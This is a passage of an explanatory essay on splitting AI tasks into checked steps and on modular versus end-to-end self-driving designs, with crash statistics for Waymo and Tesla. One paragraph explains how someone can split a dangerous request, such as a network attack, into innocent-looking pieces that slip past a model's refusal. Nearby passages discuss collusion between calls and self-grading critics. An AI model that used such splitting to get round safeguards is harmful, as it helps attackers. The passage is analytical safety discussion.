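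Checks are often simple to add. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tested a small model on questions that require finding four linked facts. Without outside checks, it answered none of ten questions and ran until it reached a limit on steps or tokens. With checks, it answered eight and declined the other two. Ordinary code, such as a test of whether the answer appeared in any retrieved text, made eight of the nine corrections across the study. But results got worse when Afoud and Wu added a planning stage that split the question into parts, with no check on the plan. The study covers only 47 runs on five different questions, and the version with checks also had better control of the agent's loop, which may explain some of the improvement.

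### When is a task worth splitting?

Splitting the work into small steps worked perfectly for Towers of Hanoi but badly for Minecraft crafting, even though each action depends on the last in both tasks. So a task can be suitable for splitting even if its steps have to happen in order.

The difference may come from what each step receives. In the puzzle, a short list contains everything the next call needs, and MAKER passes on the whole list. Kim and colleagues' agents had to compress what they knew into messages and could leave out something important. They also had to make their own plan on a fixed budget, without a vote on each action. Perhaps a system like MAKER could craft Minecraft items if it were given a plan and passed the full inventory from step to step, but neither study tested this.

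Models can sometimes work out how to split a task themselves. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini split multiplications into simpler problems and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got six-digit ones right 95 per cent of the time. Arithmetic is an easy case, because there are known ways to split it into steps and every step has an exact answer.

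The number of tools may matter too. Kim and colleagues found that inefficient coordination was more harmful on tasks with many tools, but the result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

The hospital could split its extraction job by type of information or by page. Separate calls could extract drugs, allergies, weight and kidney function, each using the full notes. This resembles the financial analysis, and code can check that each call returned something in the right format. Giving each page of the notes to a different call would be much riskier. Page one might list a blood thinner and page four might say that the patient stopped taking it in March, but neither call would receive both pages.

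### Task success and safety

All these studies mainly measure how often a system completes its task. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requires more, because an agent also has to stay within physical, legal and operational limits when its goals conflict or its information is incomplete. The best teams in financial analysis still failed 37 per cent of the time, and their success rate doesn't show how serious those failures were.

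In Gowda's results, splitting the task turned most of the smallest model's obvious failures into successes, but it left about as many mistakes that a user might not notice. When the model worked alone, about 64 of its 88 results were wrong. Of those, 51 contained no readable operation, so any program could have rejected them, and the other 13 or so looked valid. With the code's help, the model produced no unreadable output, and 13 results were wrong.

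The two questions that Afoud and Wu's checked agent declined also count as failures in a success rate, although a program that receives a clear refusal can pass the question to a person.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps would also make AI safer. Each call would have limited information and ability to act, so people could restrict and audit it more easily. Collusion between calls would be harder, and small models, which may be less dangerous, could do most of the work. They did not test these claims, and their disk-moving task gave the models no opportunity to do harm.

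Splitting work into narrow steps also makes dangerous requests harder to catch. A model that processes a whole request may detect that it is dangerous and refuse, but a single harmless-looking piece contains no sign of the danger. Somebody who wanted help attacking a computer network could therefore divide the work into innocent steps. Spera's theorem describes a similar problem, in which safe capabilities can combine into an unsafe one. Preventing this kind of misuse requires a component that processes the whole task, and that component can't be as narrow as the others.

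## What has self-driving shown about modules and end-to-end models?

Some companies have built self-driving cars as a chain of separate components and others as one large network. Cars of both kinds now drive on public roads, so driving is probably the most realistic test so far of whether splitting up a system makes it safer. Several of the companies have ended up with a design between the two.

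### What a modular chain leaves out

A modular system drives in stages. *Perception* turns sensor data into a description of the road, such as a list of vehicles, people and lanes. *Prediction* estimates where other road users will go. *Planning* chooses the car's path, or trajectory, and *control* turns that path into steering and braking. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), fixed interfaces let engineers assure each module separately and update one without assuring the whole car again, provided every module meets its specification.

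The interfaces also limit the information that reaches later modules. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically passes on only a box and a label. The box shows where a pedestrian is, but not that she is looking at her phone. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads with similar free space ahead of the car. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other has a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons have ended, so children may walk out between parked cars. A planner that receives only the free space can't distinguish the two.

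An interface can also lose information over time. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never identified that she was crossing. The modular design contributed to this failure but also helped investigators explain it, because they could follow the labels and predictions through the car's records.

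Modules can also have objectives that don't match good driving. Developers usually train a detector to find objects accurately, whether or not the car needs to react to them. A badly placed box around a distant parked car may lower the detector's score as much as one around a cyclist just ahead. A detector with a better score therefore doesn't always improve the car's driving.

The stages also depend on each other. Planning relies on a prediction of what other drivers will do, but that prediction depends on the plan, since the driver behind may brake if the car starts to merge. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that assuring each module separately is not enough here, because the loop as a whole can produce bad driving even when every value passed between the modules is permissible.

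### One network from camera to steering

An end-to-end model has no such interfaces. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle using a camera and a laser range finder and had only 29 units in its middle layer.

Tesla is the best-known company using this approach today. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, gave the company's reasons in a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He argued that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. For example, a driver approaching a large puddle must decide whether going around it is worth the risk, and no simple rule covers every case.

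Elluswamy's other main argument is that the interfaces between modules are ill-defined. When an end-to-end model makes a bad driving decision during training, training adjusts every part of the network that contributed, including the parts that process the camera images. Those parts can then learn to pick out whatever matters for driving, which addresses both the lost information and the mismatched objectives. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes him conceding that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

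Wayve, a London company, has worked on end-to-end driving since 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the usual approach then was to engineer the components largely by hand and rely on detailed maps. Wayve wanted cars that could make their own decisions in places nobody had prepared for them. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company says its model performed as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving. This suggests that ordinary driving skills carry over well between countries. The result is weak evidence about safety, since 500 hours of driving contain few of the rare events that cause serious crashes.

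In exchange, developers lose the intermediate records that let them trace a bad decision to a particular stage.

### Mobileye's case for structure

In *Autonomous decisions*, Mobileye's leaders Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) give a mathematical argument against relying on one network. They divide a learned system's error into *bias*, which remains because the system can't represent everything that matters, and *variance*, which comes from fitting the training data too closely and failing on new cases. Reducing the camera images to a list of road users and lanes adds bias, because the list may omit something important. But it reduces variance, because the planner has far fewer irrelevant details to learn from.

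Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think this trade-off is worthwhile. They repeat their earlier claim that separate modules need exponentially less data, a claim that depends on failures being nearly independent. They argue that end-to-end models have some bias too, because the network has to fit on the car's computer, and that Waymo's cars show a structured system's bias can be small enough.

Their target for a car that drives without supervision is ten million hours between failures. In 2024, they estimated that Tesla's system drove about 300 miles, or ten hours, between critical interventions by the driver, which is a millionth of the target. The Tesla estimate is now old, but the target is still useful for comparison. Ten million hours at that speed, 30 miles per hour, is 300 million miles. Showing that a car meets the target would take 900 million miles without a failure, by the rule of three.

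They then calculate how long it might take to reach the target by collecting rare failures and retraining the network on them:

- A million cars each drive one hour a day, and the system fails once in a million hours, so the fleet has about one failure a day.
- The failures come from 1,000 different rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour.
- To make failures ten times rarer, the developer has to fix 900 of the situations.
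- If the fleet encounters a new one every day and every fix works perfectly, this takes about three years.

It would take longer, because the fleet encounters a new situation every day only at the start. Once the developer has fixed half of the situations, a failure occurs every two days on average, and once 900 are fixed, every ten days. The first 500 fixes take about 1.9 years and the next 400 about 4.4 years, for a total of 6.3 years.

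The result depends heavily on the assumed number of rare situations. If ten situations, each 100 times as likely, caused all the failures, the developer would need to fix nine, which would take about 19 days. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows the real distribution. The calculation would also be the same for a modular car with the same failures. It shows that collecting more data may be a slow way to remove rare failures, but their case for modules still depends on modules having fewer rare failures to begin with.

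They also say that an end-to-end network can have a second output that lists the objects around the car, and that training it to produce this list should reduce the amount of driving data it needs. A tractor parked beside the road hardly affects the steering, so a network trained only on steering learns little from it. A network also trained to identify tractors will be better prepared when one is directly ahead.

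Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue that end-to-end training moves some hand-written code from the car into the software that selects training data. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, for example, so Tesla had to remove those cases from its training data. A bug in the selection software could train a car to drive badly, and they think it may be harder to find than a bug in the car's own code.

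Mobileye's July 2025 update, *Compound AI*, describes the company's design as a mixture of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. The company develops perception, planning and actuation separately, and uses several kinds of sensor and overlapping methods as backups. It writes some safety principles into the system as formulas, so the car doesn't have to learn them.

### Waymo's move to fewer, larger models

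Waymo is the most informative case because it has used both many small modules and a few large models, and has driven much further without a human driver than the other companies in this debate have reported. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes how the industry began with specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. It calls the result "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models, which can learn from the data what is relevant.

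A pedestrian detector is easy to test on its own, but Waymo found that a large collection of such parts was hard to maintain. This finding counts against the simplest version of the argument for narrow components, and it fits the earlier observation that changing one learned component can disrupt others that have adapted to it.

Waymo nevertheless rejects a pure end-to-end design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the system it uses instead:

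| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor fusion encoder | Combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for fast reactions |
| Driving vision-language model | Interprets unusual scenes more slowly, using camera images |
| World decoder | Predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories for the car |
| Validation layer | Checks each proposed trajectory |

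The first three parts exchange *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. Waymo can train these parts together from end to end, so the parts that process sensor data learn to produce the information the later parts use. The model also produces structured outputs that people and ordinary software can use, such as objects and road features. Waymo uses these to check the car's decisions, run simulations and evaluate its driving.

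The structured outputs restore only some of the traceability that a pure end-to-end model lacks. The planner also receives the embeddings, so a correct list of objects doesn't prove that the planner used the list correctly. Engineers can write a contract for the list, but it is hard to see how they could write one for the embeddings.

The vision-language model began as a general-purpose model. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned it on driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. A planner that considered only free space might drive past, while the vision-language model can suggest another route because it has learned about fires from other sources. Waymo says such models are too slow and too poor at judging space to control the car directly, so this one only provides suggestions to the rest of the system.

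### A safety check that is partly learned

The validation layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says the layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer resembles the monitor in the Simplex design, which can override a more complex controller.

However, Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer may be very reliable, but a partly learned check doesn't provide the proven guarantee of a Simplex design. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a last guard that uses no AI.

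It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but says that the main model's structured outputs help with validation and that the model's world decoder produces signals for checking trajectories. If the layer relies on the main model's list of objects, it will miss any objects the list omits.

The same concern applies to Waymo's testing, which uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving system would be "grading its own homework". But it builds the driving system, simulator and Critic from the same foundation model. If that model has a blind spot for some rare situation, the car might handle it badly, the simulator might never produce it, and the Critic might not flag it. Waymo reduces the risk of such a common-cause failure by also using human experts and real driving to judge when its software is ready.

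Waymo's cars broke a traffic law that is easy to state when they drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and recalled its software that December. On 6 November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after that fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles covered at 2,895. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

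The car might break this rule because the perception software fails to detect the stop arm, the planner wrongly identifies which lanes have to stop, or the validation layer doesn't include the rule. Structured outputs should help Waymo's engineers find the cause. But the case shows that a car with a separate check on traffic laws can break the same law repeatedly, even after its developer has tried to fix the problem.

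### General Motors' middle path

General Motors (GM) published a similar position in March 2026. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, compares four designs:

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modular | Needs little data, and engineers can inspect and test each part | Adapts poorly to new places and rare situations |
| End-to-end | Improves with large amounts of unlabelled driving data | Needs a lot of data, and is hard to inspect and validate |
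| End-to-end with guardrails | Safer than end-to-end alone | Still hard to inspect and validate |
| GM's "Compound AI" | Keeps end-to-end learning but adds readable outputs and guardrails | Agarwal lists no disadvantages |

GM's design is close to Waymo's. The trajectory generator receives both embeddings and a readable list of objects and map features, and guardrails then check the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal argues that the readable outputs let engineers test components separately. Engineers can test the list, but the embeddings again carry information that those tests don't cover. He gives no measurements to support the comparison.

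Mobileye also calls its design "Compound AI" but puts more emphasis on developing each layer separately, so engineers may not be able to test the two systems in the same way.

All these companies benefit commercially from the designs they recommend. Mobileye sells chips and driving systems built on its approach. GM plans to derive a range of products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from one system. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so the company gains if customers and regulators accept that better AI can replace other sensors. Wayve licenses its software to carmakers and, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, does without high-definition maps or engineering for particular places. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its long head start.

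### The crash records

Waymo has by far the best safety evidence, partly because it publishes how many miles its cars drive without anyone in the driver's seat. It reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study released as a preprint by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even very minor contacts, while people often don't report crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives figures from an earlier, peer-reviewed study of Waymo's cars.

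| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash or injury | Difference from human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer-reviewed study | 56 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| Waymo's own data | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo's own data | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo's own data | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
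| IIHS | About 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% fewer |

These sources partly cover the same driving, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Waymo's figure for serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is right, the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent, even allowing for chance in such a small number. The IIHS result varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) cautions that the Austin sample was small.

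Injury figures make robotaxis look slightly safer than they are, because an empty taxi has no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Somebody was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes it compared and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When only occupied driverless cars are counted, the driverless figure rises to 44 per cent. Waymo's airbag figure should depend much less on whether the car has passengers, and it also shows a large reduction.

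There is much less evidence on Tesla. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes of Tesla robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It calculated that this was about four times the crash rate for people driving Teslas, based on Tesla's figures, and eight times the rate for average American drivers, based on a federal estimate.

Those multiples depend heavily on what counts as a crash. IIHS judged that people would have reported only 22 per cent of the incidents in its sample. If the same were true of Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would count, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study, according to Smart Cities Dive. Federal reporting rules have excluded more minor incidents since June 2025, so the share of Tesla's crashes that people would have reported is probably higher than 22 per cent, and its record worse than this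 suggests. But 14 crashes are too few, and their severity too unclear, to support a precise comparison.

The record of Tesla's newer Cybercab is even shorter. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the two months after the Cybercab's service began. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres per hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Without the distance driven, these counts do not give a crash rate. Wayve has no driverless record in London, where a trained driver still supervises its Uber rides, according to IoT Insider.

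### Why the records can't isolate the architecture

Waymo's cars have a strong safety record and a partly structured design, but they differ from Tesla's in many other ways. Waymo uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's robotaxis have only cameras, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes. If lidar can detect a person in the dark and a camera can't, Waymo's car may avoid a crash because of its sensors rather than how its software is divided.

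Supervision also differed. Tesla's Austin service began with safety monitors in the cars, who may have prevented some crashes, while the Waymo figures above come from cars without a human driver.

The cars also drive in different places. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that drove exactly as people do would appear more than three times as safe in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Adjusting for this requires each company's mileage by city, which Waymo publishes and most of its competitors don't.

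Even Waymo's safety record covers more than one architecture. The company moved gradually from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones while expanding to new cities and collecting more data. A fall in its crash rate over time could come from any of these changes.

A fair test would put two designs in the same car, with the same sensors and maps, on the same streets. Waymo may have come closest. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. His account is relevant because Waymo had access to both designs, but neither the interview nor Waymo's August post includes results from the comparison.
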